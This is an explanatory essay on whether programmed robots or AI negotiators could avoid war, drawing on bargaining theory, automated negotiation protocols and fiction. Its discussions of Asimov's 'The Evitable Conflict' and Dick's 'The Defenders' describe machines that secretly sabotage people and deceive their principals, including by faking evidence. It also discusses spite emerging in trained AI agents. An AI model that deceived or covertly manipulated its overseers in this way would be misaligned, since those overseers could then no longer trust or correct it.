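# Could Properly Programmed Robots Avoid War? Bargaining Between Machines and the Limits of Hand-Written Rules

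## The claim that properly programmed robots would not fight

Engineers and novelists have argued for more than a century that machines could end war. In one version of this argument, properly programmed robots would settle their disputes with each other by negotiation and never fight. A robot does not act out of wounded pride. War destroys things that both sides value, so two robots that can calculate well ought to find a deal that avoids the destruction.

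The hope that robots "programmed properly" would not fight depends on two separate claims. The first is that well-designed machines could always find a settlement and keep to it. The second is that people could write the program that makes machines behave this way. Either could be true without the other. A mathematician might prove that ideal bargainers never fight without knowing how to build one, and a team might write flawless software for a negotiator that then meets a rival it has no way to trust.

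### Why war is a puzzle for good calculators

Suppose two neighbours go to court over a strip of garden worth 10,000 euros. Each has an even chance of winning and will pay a lawyer 2,000 euros. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so each neighbour can expect 0.5 × 10,000 − 2,000, or 3,000 euros. Together they can expect 6,000 euros from a strip worth 10,000, and the lawyers get the rest. War works the same way, with far larger losses. Somebody ends up with the territory, but only after the fighting has used up lives, cities and money that the two sides could have kept. Some settlement will therefore usually suit both sides better than a war.

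In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton defines a conflict as costly if there was another outcome that every party preferred to the one they got. The puzzle is why rational parties would ever end up in one. A rational party here is one that chooses whatever has the highest expected value by its own preferences, which can include hurting a rival. If a party enjoys hurting its rival, the satisfaction offsets some of its losses from fighting. Clifton thinks it is unlikely to offset all of them, but even mild spite shrinks the set of deals the party prefers to fighting.

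Each side's best move also depends on what the other side does. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. Some equilibria are bad for everyone in them. Two rival shops may both open on Sundays although both owners would rather stay at home, because a shop that closed alone would lose its customers to the other. Game theorists call this pattern the Prisoner's Dilemma. It gives a reason to doubt that properly programmed robots would not fight, since both owners calculate correctly and still end up worse off than if both had closed.

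### What "programming" can mean

A rule-based program follows explicit instructions that its programmers wrote in the form "if this holds, do that". For example, a thermostat follows the rule "if the room is colder than 19 degrees, switch the heating on". The program's full set of rules is its rule base.

A learned policy also maps situations to actions, but the system obtains it by training on data or by trial and error. A mail program's junk filter, for example, learns to sort new messages by training on many that people have marked as junk, without a programmer writing down what junk looks like.

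A specification is a precise statement, usually in logic or mathematics, of what a system must and must not do. A lift's specification might include the rule that the doors open only when the car is level with a floor, which an engineer can check. "Never start an unjust war" is not yet a specification, because nobody has defined "unjust" in terms that a program could test.

An open environment is a setting in which nobody can list all the relevant situations in advance. A city street is open because a driver may meet anything from a mattress to a loose horse, whereas chess is closed because its rules fix every legal position. War is among the most open settings, partly because the enemy looks for situations that the other side's programmers did not anticipate. *Part II: Killer Robots, a Third Revolution in Warfare*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, notes that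 people who are relaxed about autonomous weapons seem to assume that programmers could provide for all the confusion of war, and adds that those programmers would be ordinary, biased human beings. Written rules tend to fail in open environments, so the claim that properly programmed robots would not fight is weak wherever it relies on rules alone.

### Three different hopes under one name

People who say that robots would not fight may have quite different robots in mind.

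Some mean **machines that negotiate for states**. Existing proposals are often much more modest. OODA Loop's *Future wars will be waged with robots. But so might future peace* (2019) summarises research in which AI helps leaders overcome barriers of language and culture, identifies causes of a conflict that the parties have missed, and leaves fewer big decisions to intuition. People still do the negotiating. The stronger idea is to have software do the bargaining. That software would have the state's secrets and the same difficulty making promises that a rival will believe. Its success therefore depends on overcoming the two obstacles that the theory of war treats as central, hidden strength and untrustworthy deals. Experiments in which current AI systems play out crises and negotiations also provide direct evidence on this idea.

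Others mean **robot soldiers that obey rules**. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might follow the laws of war as well as human soldiers do, or better, and so kill fewer civilians. Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) describes his method. Arkin starts with the set of all lethal actions open to the robot, then applies constraints from the Geneva Conventions and other widely accepted norms, such as the ban on attacking soldiers who have surrendered. The robot may take only the actions that satisfy these constraints. This is a very pure example of a hand-written rule base, and it can be no better than the robot's ability to recognise a surrender. Whether the proposal would work depends partly on what written rules can cover, what a proof can guarantee about them and how much effort they take to maintain.

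However, Arkin's claim is about conduct in a war already under way. A robot that never harms a prisoner can still be used in a war of conquest. Whether robot soldiers make war rarer depends on the aims of the people who send them and on what those people do once they have less to lose by fighting.

The remaining possibility is **AI systems with aims of their own**, which bargain for themselves. Clifton discusses AGIs (artificial general intelligences, hypothetical systems with broadly human-level ability or more) and acknowledges that they might have ways to avoid war that no human government has. An AGI might let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood its commitments, or two AGIs might build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton still thinks very capable systems might fight. For example, a system in a race might not have time to design a transparent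 successor, and AGIs might be able to start a war well before they can prove their good faith.

One of the bargaining parties may be human. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies bargaining theory to the hope that people and AI will go on benefiting each other, and concludes that this relationship is unstable when their capabilities are unequal. In that analysis, disagreement need not mean war. The paper also reports the contrary view of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who expects AI systems to stay subservient however intelligent they become, because humans set their goals. If LeCun is right, this case is again one of machines serving a principal. If he is wrong, much depends on whether an AI would keep its word. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, traces human promise-keeping partly to emotions such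 as honour, which an artificial mind need not share. That is a reason to doubt one source of trust, but it does not apply to Clifton's successor machine, which would keep the treaty because its builders gave it no other goal.

The three hopes need separate evidence, because even if all of Arkin's claims are correct, a negotiating machine would be no more likely to reach a deal.

### The history of the hope

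The inventor Nikola Tesla made an early version of this claim in an essay of June 1900, which PBS reproduces. He had once believed that terrible enough weapons would end war, but had come to think this a profound mistake, because each new weapon only prompted more effort. He now expected armies to shrink until "machine must fight machine" while the nations merely watched, and then, he wrote, "peace will be assured". He was also confident that his automaton would act with judgement in any unforeseen case, because he could "easily" convey his own intelligence to it. So far he had built only a boat that he steered by radio. Tesla's scheme involves no bargaining. Peace is supposed to follow because no people die in the fighting, but it is at least as likely that governments would go to war more readily if none of their people would die.

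Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared together in his 1942 story "Runaround", are the best-known attempt at a program for safe machines. They form a short rule base with a strict order of priority. First, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws.

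Asimov's Three Laws omit much that peace would require. The First Law would stop a robot from shooting a soldier but not from shooting another robot, and none of the three specifies how robots with rival owners should divide anything. Asimov also based many of his plots on the Laws going wrong. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep destroying themselves by rushing into radiation to rescue people who are in no danger. The engineers fix this by deleting the clause about harm through inaction. A robot without that clause could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight, and then decide not to.

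Asimov writes about war in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950). Four giant computers, the Machines, run the economies of the Earth's four regions. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, says that their work "puts an end to war". Nobody is unemployed and nothing is scarce, so people no longer have a reason to quarrel over who should own the means of production. But small things have started to go wrong. There are 20,000 tons of surplus steel, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a club of powerful men who resent taking instructions from a computer.

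The robot psychologist Susan Calvin argues instead that the Machines are making the errors on purpose, and that each error causes a member of the Society to lose his position. She thinks the First Law now protects humanity as a whole, and since losing the Machines would harm humanity, they quietly remove the people who threaten them. They conceal the reason because the truth would make people unhappy. Calvin admits that this is a guess.

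The four Machines in the story share one aim and do not represent the regions against one another, so they have nothing to negotiate. War ends because they have taken away the things people fought over, along with the influence of anyone likely to restart the fighting. Readers sometimes take the story as a picture of machines reasoning their way to peace with each other, but it describes rule by a kindly administrator, which would need a quite different argument from one about bargaining.

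The story does not support the programming claim either. Human mathematicians designed one artificial brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and repeated the step until, after ten rounds, no person could check the result. Asimov also gives an example of knowledge that is hard to write down. Cotton buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and perhaps touching it with the tongue. No chemist knows exactly what they are testing and the buyers cannot explain it, so there is no data to give the Machine. A present-day engineer would use a learned policy for this task.

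Philip K. Dick's *The Defenders* (1953) comes closer to the claim. American and Soviet robots fight a nuclear war on the surface while the people shelter underground. The robots analyse the purpose of the war, find none beyond a human need to direct hatred at outsiders, and stop fighting. For eight years they destroy the weapons that arrive from below and send back photographs of ruined cities, which they stage with tabletop models. These robots refuse to fight each other, but they do it by deceiving both of their principals, and no government would knowingly buy such an army. When a party of Americans discovers the hoax, their first thought is that knowing the truth gives them an edge over the Soviets.

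More recently, Sorin Matei, a researcher in communication technology, made a proposal in *The First (and Only) Law of Robotic Warfare*, published in 2021 in the military journal The Strategy Bridge. He argued that the danger lies in robots' obedience, which people who fear a robot rebellion overlook. Machines that carry out orders with near-perfect precision would destroy both armies if the opponents were equal. If they were unequal, he expects the ratio of forces to predict the result. He cites Lanchester's square law, under which the fighting strength of a force grows with the square of its size. If 1,000 machines fight 600 of the same quality until one side is destroyed, the larger side has √(1,000² − 600²) = 800 machines left.

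Two computers that can both do this calculation can predict the result before the first shot, which seems to give them a reason to settle. Matei is more pessimistic, partly because he sees war as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and thinks wartime negotiation ends "at gunpoint". His own scenario of equal armies does not fit that description, because both armies lose nearly everything. It is much closer to the example of the two shops, and Matei himself compares it to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

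His remedy is to program war machines with the Golden Rule, so that each treats other machines and humans as it would want them to treat it, and to give them a fear of their own annihilation. Several independent routines, each with slightly different information and a command to preserve itself, would make every decision together. The machine would be judged on how likely it was to respect other machines and its human operators, not on efficiency. The Strategy Bridge essay presents this as a thought experiment and puts the full technical solution decades away.

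Matei is right to worry about obedience, because an obedient machine will fight whatever war its principal chooses. The proposed remedy is much weaker. It works only if both sides adopt it, and Matei concedes that one side will always be tempted to release its weapons with minimal human control. A machine that values its own survival highly may hold its fire, or it may shoot first when it expects an attack. Applying the Golden Rule also requires the machine to want something, and an engineer would have to specify what. It is hard to see what a missile, whose job is to destroy itself, could want.

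## Why a settlement both sides prefer to war usually exists

In Matei's scenario, two equal armies destroy each other, and both owners would have done better to settle beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that, under fairly weak assumptions, any two states facing a costly war have a range of settlements that both would prefer to fighting, even if their armies are unequal.

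### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B both claim a territory. Let x be A's share, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (all of it), so that B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both greater than zero and measured as fractions of the territory's value.

A's expected value from war is its chance of winning minus its costs, or p − cA. B's is 1 − p − cB. A prefers a settlement to war if its share, x, is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if its share, 1 − x, is greater than 1 − p − cB, which means x is less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between p − cA and p + cB, an interval called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so the range cannot be empty as long as fighting costs something.

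If a territory is worth 100, with p = 0.6, cA = 10 and cB = 15, fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 15 = 25 to B. A will accept any share above 50, and B will accept any share above 25, which leaves A with less than 75. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 75 to war. The width of this range, 25, is the sum of the 10 and 15 they would lose by fighting.

Two states can both expect to gain from war and still have no reason to fight. In the example, A expects to gain 50 from war and B expects to gain 25, but a split of 60 to 40 would give A 10 more than war would and B 15 more. Many historians and political scientists believe that some wars happen simply because both sides think them worth the cost, but Fearon argues that this explains much less than it seems to.

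The range of acceptable settlements also depends on how large the costs of war are relative to the value of the territory. If the territory were worth only 20 and the war still cost 10 and 15, B would expect 8 − 15 = −7 from fighting and would rather hand over the whole territory than fight. If war over the original territory cost each side only 1, the range would run from 59 to 61, leaving negotiators very little room for error.

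Suppose A currently holds 40 of the 100. A would gain by attacking, since war is worth 50 to it, but B can prevent the attack by handing over another 10. That leaves B with 50 instead of the 25 it could expect from war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in models like this one, a state that knows exactly what its rival can do always prefers buying the rival off to fighting, however much it has to concede. He thinks this gives a strange account of 1939, since Britain became more certain about Hitler's aims after he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and this made it more willing to fight. So the existence of a bargaining range does not guarantee that states will settle within it, even when they understand each other well.

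### A concession rule that a machine can follow

A and B can know the range and still disagree, because A wants 75 and B wants A to have only 50. People usually deal with this by haggling. The computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin turned haggling into explicit rules for machines in the book *Rules of Encounter* (1994). In game theory, a strategy is a set of rules that a player adopts before the game and follows throughout. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein observe that this definition fits computers well but people badly.

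They distinguish the protocol, which fixes what moves are legal, from the strategy that each designer puts into a machine. In chess, the protocol would be the rules for moving the pieces and the strategy would be a player's way of choosing a move. Their best-known protocol is the monotonic concession protocol, which Endriss (2006) sets out in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*:

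1. Both machines propose a deal at the same time.
2. If one machine likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, they adopt that proposal. If this is true of both machines, they toss a coin.
3. Otherwise, each machine either makes a new proposal that is better for its opponent or repeats its old one.
4. If neither concedes in the same round, the talks fail. Here that means war.

The talks must end eventually, because the list of possible deals is finite and each concession moves a machine further along it.

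The protocol leaves open who should concede and by how much. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed an answer in 1930. Call the amount by which a deal beats war a machine's gain, so that A's gain is x − 50 and B's is 75 − x on the scale of 100. Each machine's willingness to risk a breakdown is

(gain from its own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) ÷ gain from its own proposal.

The top of the fraction is what the machine would lose by giving in, and the bottom is what it would lose by going to war. The machine with the lower fraction has relatively more to lose from war, so it concedes just enough that the other machine has to concede next. If the fractions are equal, both concede.

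Suppose the machines bargain in whole units. A opens by demanding 75, the most it could get, and B opens with a generous offer of 56.

| Round | A demands | B offers A | A's willingness to risk war | B's willingness to risk war | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 56 | 0.76 | 1.00 | A |
| 2 | 68 | 56 | 0.67 | 0.63 | B |
| 3 | 68 | 58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | A |
| 4 | 66 | 58 | 0.50 | 0.47 | B |
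| 5 | 66 | 60 | 0.38 | 0.40 | A |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 0.29 | 0.27 | B |
| 7 | 64 | 62 | 0.14 | 0.15 | A |

In round 1, A would gain 25 from its own proposal and 6 from B's, so its figure is (25 − 6) ÷ 25 = 0.76. B would gain 19 from its own proposal and nothing from A's, so its figure is 1. A therefore drops to 68. After round 7, A comes down to 62, which B has already offered, so they have a deal.

### Which split the rule picks

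Endriss shows that under Zeuthen's rule, the machine whose proposal has the lower product of the two sides' gains always concedes. In round 1, A's proposal has a product of 25 × 0 = 0 and B's has a product of 6 × 19 = 114, so A moves. The talks therefore end at a deal that makes this product as large as possible, which game theorists call the Nash bargaining solution. Here the product is (x − 50)(75 − x), which peaks halfway along the range, at 62.5. In whole units, 62 and 63 tie with a product of 156.

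Nash arrived at the solution by asking what conditions a fair deal should meet. Neither party should do worse than it would without a deal. No other deal should help one party without hurting the other. Parties in identical positions should get the same. The choice of deal should not depend on whether a party counts in dollars or cents, and removing deals that were not chosen should not change it. Maximising the product is the only method that meets all these conditions.

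The Nash solution is fair only in the narrow sense that it splits what the two sides save by not fighting, taking their fighting strength as given. If war became more painful for B and cB rose from 15 to 35, the range would stretch from 50 to 95 and the Nash solution would give A 72.5. B would lose another 10 units of territory just because war would hurt it more. Two machines using this rule would avoid war, but a weak country might dislike the terms.

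Zeuthen's rule also has a flaw in its last step. Suppose each machine opens with its own best deal, A at 75 and B at 50. Their figures are equal in every round, so both concede one unit at a time until A demands 63 and B offers 62. The rule requires both to concede once more and toss a coin between the two deals. But if A knows that B is about to concede, A does better by holding out for 63. B has the same reason to hold out, and if both do, they go to war over a single unit of territory. In the 2006 lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation*, Endriss compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

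Designers can remove the incentive to cheat by making each machine choose at random at this point. If B concedes with probability q, A's expected gain is 13q if it holds out and 12.5q + 12(1 − q) if it concedes. These are equal when q = 0.96, and the same is true with the roles reversed, so if each machine concedes 96 per cent of the time, neither gains by doing anything else. But both will then hold out in 0.04 × 0.04 of cases, so one negotiation in 625 ends in war even though the machines know everything about each other and calculate perfectly.

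A much simpler protocol avoids the problem. Each machine submits one proposal, and the proposal with the higher product wins. Neither machine can do better than to propose its favourite among the deals with the highest product. Endriss asks why anyone would agree to use such a protocol. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the machines' designers agree on it beforehand. This assumption is reasonable for companies whose computers share a telephone network. Hostile states, however, would first have to negotiate over the negotiating software, and the side that expected to do badly under the Nash solution would have a reason to refuse.

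Without such an agreement, nothing forces both sides to use Zeuthen's rule. Lecture notes from the University of Freiburg (2004) describe another equilibrium under the concession protocol, in which one player never concedes and the other always does, because conceding is the best reply to an opponent that never will. In the territorial dispute, A could get 74 by insisting on it, provided B was sure that A would not budge. But if both designers build stubborn machines in the hope of facing one that concedes, the talks fail at once.

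All of this also assumes that each machine knows what every deal is worth to the other. If those values are private, a machine may not be able to tell which of its proposals are concessions.

### Preferences that shrink the range

Fearon's proof assumes that both sides accept that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently, that neither has a taste for gambling, and that they can divide the prize finely. The first assumption is hard to reject for anyone who accepts probabilities at all, but the others can fail, and machines could have preferences that few human leaders share.

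A taste for risk can eliminate the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Lecture notes from Florida State University represent this taste by raising each side's share of the territory to a power. With a power of 2, half the territory is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so a state would rather toss a coin for everything than take half for certain. On the numbers used here, A would then insist on about 71 of the 100, while B would let it have no more than 50, so no settlement would satisfy both. With a power of one half, which describes states that dislike gambling, the range widens to between 25 and about 94.

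Fearon doubts that many leaders have had a taste for this sort of risk, since a ruler who kept taking such gambles would eventually lose the state. He allows that Hitler may have been an exception. This argument is less reassuring for a new machine, which has not been through that kind of selection. A developer could accidentally give it a taste for risk, for example by rewarding it only for complete victories.

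Spite also narrows the range. Suppose each side values one unit of harm to the other at half a unit of gain to itself. A still loses 10 by going to war, but it values B's loss of 15 as a gain of 7.5, so its net loss is 2.5. Conceding a unit of territory now lowers A's payoff by 1.5, because A loses the unit and also dislikes B's gaining it. A will therefore give up at most 2.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.7, of the 60 it could expect to win by fighting. By the same calculation, B will give up at most about 6.7. The range shrinks from 50–75 to roughly 58–67. If each side cared as much about hurting the other as about its own gain, the range would vanish.

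Spite can arise without anyone programming it. Clifton notes that if developers select the agents that perform best relative to their opponents, an agent can do well by sacrificing some of its own score to lower a rival's. Many competitive games reward this, so a machine that learned to negotiate by winning tournaments might be poorly suited to diplomacy.

An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything less than the settlement it prefers. If A insists on at least 70 and B refuses to give more than 55, both demands are well inside the range, but no deal satisfies both. Clifton thinks agents this unforgiving are unlikely. Milder versions still narrow the range, which makes a deal easier to miss when something else goes wrong.

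Programmers can also remove the bargaining range by measuring gains from the wrong starting point. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe two robots working with toy blocks. One robot wants the white block on top of another block in the second slot, and the other wants the black block on top of another block in the first. Either robot could achieve its own goal alone in two operations by putting its block on top of the other robot's. Achieving both goals takes eight operations because the robots have to bring in two grey blocks first.

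If each robot compares a deal with the number of operations the job would take if it were alone in the world, any deal leaves at least one of them worse off, so they never agree. If each instead compares the deal with the most operations it is willing to perform, say five, they can toss a coin to decide who performs six and who performs two. Each then expects to perform four, and both are satisfied. A military machine built on the first design would compare every offer with a world in which the enemy does not exist, so no rival could offer it enough.

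### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some prizes cannot be divided. Only one prince could be king of Spain, for example, and a dispute over who should take the throne helped start the Franco-Prussian War. If the whole prize must go to either A or B, neither outcome falls between 50 and 75.

Fearon accepts that this could explain a war in principle but doubts that it explains many. States usually argue over several things at once, so they can trade a loss on one issue for a gain on another. They can also pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting. Fearon admits that such arrangements are often impossible in practice. Two kings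 could have taken turns ruling Spain, but the Spanish would not have accepted it. In his view the obstacle is usually domestic politics. A machine negotiator would probably be no freer than a human one if the same public had to accept the deal.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisible prizes never remove the bargaining range. War is itself a kind of lottery, but one in which both sides suffer heavy losses. If A and B instead drew lots for the whole territory and A had a 60 per cent chance of winning, A could expect 60 rather than the 50 it expects from war, and B could expect 40 rather than 25. The argument also works for states that like risk, since they get the same gamble without the losses of war.

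The loser of a lottery may still prefer to fight. If A and B instead divide the territory 62 to 38, neither gains by attacking later, because war is worth only 50 to A and 25 to B. But if B loses a lottery, it can accept 0 or fight for an expected 25, and if A loses, it can fight for an expected 50. Clifton makes the same point about two countries that draw lots for a holy site, where the loser has no reason to give way unless something binds it to the result. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is useless if the loser can go to court anyway. He concludes that wars over indivisible prizes really happen because neither side can rely on the other's promises.

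A side payment can fail in the same way. If A takes the holy site and pays B a lump sum, B can keep the money and still fight for the site. Payments that continue only while the peace lasts would work better, because B would lose the remaining payments by attacking.

### What still causes war between rational agents

Fearon assumes that states will find a good equilibrium if one exists. Clifton assumes only that the agents are rational, and tries to list every cause of costly conflict between them. Clifton argues informally that the list is complete, setting aside a few cases as implausible.

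One cause of war is a prize that can't be divided, when the parties have no way to draw lots for it. Another is getting stuck in a bad equilibrium. For example, two hunters could catch a stag together, but each goes after a hare because each expects the other to do so. Clifton thinks rational agents are unlikely to get stuck like this. An agent could conceivably also refuse to cooperate because it feared meeting an opponent that punishes cooperation, though Clifton considers this far-fetched.

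Miscoordination is more serious. Both sides want a peaceful outcome, but they guess wrongly about each other, like the two machines that hold out at 63 and 62. In the worst version, each side commits in advance to accept only certain deals, without knowing what the other has done, and the two commitments turn out to be incompatible. Making machines better at committing themselves does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Clifton suggests that agents could commit to a fallback, so that if their first demands clash, they move to a second round of bargaining, and then to a third if necessary. That should help, but only if both sides build in the fallback before they need it.

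The two remaining causes are also the ones Fearon considered most important. The first is private information that a side has reason to keep to itself. Country A may attack because it thinks B will probably give in quickly, and find out too late that B was willing to fight. The second is a side's inability to make a promise its rival will believe. If A expects B to become much stronger soon, B's promise not to exploit its new strength could prevent a war if A believed it, but A may attack now because it cannot hold B to that promise.

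## How hidden strength and bluffing lead to war

A bargaining range does little to prevent war if the two sides disagree about where it lies. Suppose A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning the territory, worth 100, while B thinks its own chance is 70 per cent. If war would cost A 10 and B 15, A will insist on at least 80 − 10 = 70 and B on at least 70 − 15 = 55. These demands add up to 125, more than the 100 available, so no split satisfies both.

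A and B cannot both be right, because their chances of winning the same war cannot add up to 150 per cent. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in arguing that two fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate. So if both are rational, each must know something that the other doesn't.

The obvious remedy is for both sides to reveal what they are hiding. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) retell a story from Jorge Luis Borges, which they call apocryphal, about generals in 15th-century Italy. Once their armies had assembled, the generals compared numbers, strength and positions and decided who had to lose, without any bloodshed. Real generals have good reasons not to do this, and most of those reasons would apply to machines as well.

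### A rational gamble on war

War can break out even when both sides agree on who would probably win. Suppose A and B both know that A has a 60 per cent chance of victory and that war would cost A 10. War would cost B 25 with probability q and 5 otherwise, and only B knows which. A high-cost B can therefore expect 40 − 25 = 15 from fighting, and a low-cost B can expect 40 − 5 = 35.

A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. If B accepts whenever the offer is at least as good as war, only two offers make sense for A.

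| A offers B | If war would cost B 25 | If war would cost B 5 | A's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | B accepts, A keeps 65 | B accepts, A keeps 65 | 65 |
| 15 | B accepts, A keeps 85 | B fights, A expects 50 | 85q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 35q |

The low offer is worth more to A when 50 + 35q is greater than 65, which means q is greater than 3/7. At q = 0.7 the low offer is worth 74.5 to A, so a perfectly rational A offers 15 and accepts a 30 per cent chance of war.

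If war comes, A expects 50 from it and B expects 35, although any split that gave A between 50 and 65 would have left neither worse off. A still made no mistake given what it knew, so better arithmetic would not change its decision. At q = 0.7, A would stop gambling only if war cost it more than about 42. Fearon proves more generally that when B's cost can take any value on a continuous scale and A's own cost is small enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war.

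Someone who knew everything A knows could not predict whether this crisis would end in war. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Why honest talk changes nothing

A could ask B what a war would cost it. A low-cost B would truthfully answer 5. A high-cost B would also answer 5, because A would raise its offer from 15 to 35 if it believed this. A therefore learns nothing from the answer and still offers 15. Fearon shows that in his model, when B loses nothing by making an announcement, A makes the same demand whatever B says and the risk of war stays the same, unless A picks its demands at random.

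He gives the crisis of July 1914 as an example. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not put up with threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but the Germans had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how firmly he supported Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

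A better-designed negotiating procedure would not solve this problem. In the models that *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) analyses, a procedure that never ends in war must give each side the same payoff whatever its private information, because otherwise some leaders would gain by lying. In the example, a low-cost B will fight if offered less than 35, so a procedure that guarantees peace has to give a high-cost B 35 too. That leaves A with at most 65, and at q = 0.7 A would rather take its gamble. This applies to machines as much as to diplomats, as long as neither side can check the other's claims.

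B can try to back its words with an action that involves sacrifice or risk. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad and making public threats that leaders could not back down from without losing support at home. Such an action is convincing only if a bluffer would be reluctant to take it, and actions that carry a real risk of war meet this condition well.

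Suppose A splits the savings from peace evenly once it is sure of B's costs, so that a low-cost B gets 42.5 and a high-cost B gets 32.5. B can mobilise its army to show that its costs are low, but mobilising sets off a war with probability r. A high-cost B that bluffs by mobilising can expect 42.5 − 27.5r, so r has to be at least 10 ÷ 27.5, or about 36 per cent, to make bluffing unprofitable. A low-cost B will still mobilise, because otherwise A would offer it only 32.5 and it would do better to fight for 35. With a 30 per cent chance that B's costs are low, the overall risk of war is about 11 per cent. That is better than 30 per cent, but a low-cost B that is telling the truth still has to run a 36 per cent risk of war to convince A. Fearon notes that costly signals can sometimes increase the danger.

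### Proof instead of talk

Machines might do better if they could prove what they say. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that the ability to prove private information can be enough to reveal all of it. Suppose B's army is equally likely to be any of four grades, from 1 (weakest) to 4 (strongest), and B can invite inspectors to confirm the grade. If B never invites them, A will assume the average grade, 2.5. B would gain from an inspection if its army were grade 4, so in that case it invites them. A then knows that if B stays silent, its army is grade 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. B therefore has a reason to invite inspectors if its army is grade 3 as well. That lowers the average for a silent B to 1.5, so B also invites them if its army is grade 2. Only a grade 1 army has nothing to gain from an inspection, so if B stays silent, A can conclude that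 B's army is grade 1.

Game theorists call this process unravelling. If it worked between states, A would know what B would accept and would have no reason to gamble.

Inspections cost something, but a modest cost need not prevent full disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) studies company managers who decide whether to tell investors what they know. Full disclosure remains an equilibrium as long as almost every manager would do at least as well by paying the cost and revealing the truth as by letting investors assume the worst.

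The terms B gets after an inspection can be a bigger obstacle. In the example with two possible costs, A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A low-cost B that proves its costs gets 35, exactly what it expects from fighting, so even a tiny inspection cost would make it refuse and fight. If A instead splits the savings from peace evenly, B gets 42.5 and will accept an inspection that costs up to 7.5. A machine that wants its rival to accept inspection should therefore commit in advance to sharing the savings.

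The ability to prove a secret can also hurt the side that has it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses cases in which a party that learns the other's secret uses it to push the other down to the least it will accept. In some equilibria, the party with the secret would have been better off if it could not prove it. Suppose q is only 0.3, so A plays safe and offers B 35 whatever B's costs are. If B becomes able to prove its costs, a low-cost B may do so, and A will then treat silence as a sign of high costs and offer 15. B's average payoff falls from 35 to 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 15 = 29. A government that does not yet know what its next war would cost might therefore prefer a negotiating machine that cannot prove anything.

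### When proof exposes a weakness

In 1904 the Russians were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. According to Fearon, the Japanese had much better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved over the previous decade. Nearly all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had done the same. But the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

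DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a model with the same difficulty. Country 2's army may be weak or strong, and it has a vulnerable spot in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it does not attack if both places are equally likely. Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors assess its army, but they would also find the vulnerable spot. If Country 2 refuses inspection and Country 1 thinks a strong army unlikely enough, Country 1 makes a low offer, and a strong Country 2 goes to war.

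The same thing can happen to B. B gains 7.5 by proving its low costs if A splits the savings evenly, but B will refuse the inspection if it also lets A do 12 units of damage. Clifton points out that unravelling works again if B can prove its strength while hiding the weak spot. That may be difficult in practice, since an inspector who counts the tanks also sees where they are.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure. Each side submits a program that examines the other side's program before acting. This program reveals its side's secrets only if the other program will do the same and carry out the agreed deal. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side, which in a territorial dispute could mean fighting.

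They prove that an outcome can be an equilibrium of this game if it meets two requirements. First, some combination of actions, possibly chosen by lottery, must be able to produce it. Second, each side, knowing only its own secrets, must expect to do at least as well as it could if the others did their best to punish it. Any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, can therefore be an equilibrium if it meets the second requirement.

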